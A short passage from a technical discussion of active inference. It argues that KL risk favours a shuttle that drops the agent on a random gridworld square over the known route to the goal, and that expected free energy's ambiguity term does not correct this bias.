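That drive is useful in this grid because every unfamiliar plan leads somewhere definite, and trying it removes the uncertainty. But KL risk would give the same advantage to a shuttle that always dropped the agent on a random square. With hard preferences and only a final target, four shuttle rides would have a KL risk of 7.62, against 13.90 for the known route to the goal. Expected free energy would not correct this, because ambiguity is zero when the agent can always see which square it is on. Repeated rides would not make the shuttle's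 next destination any more predictable, so the shuttle would keep its lower score.
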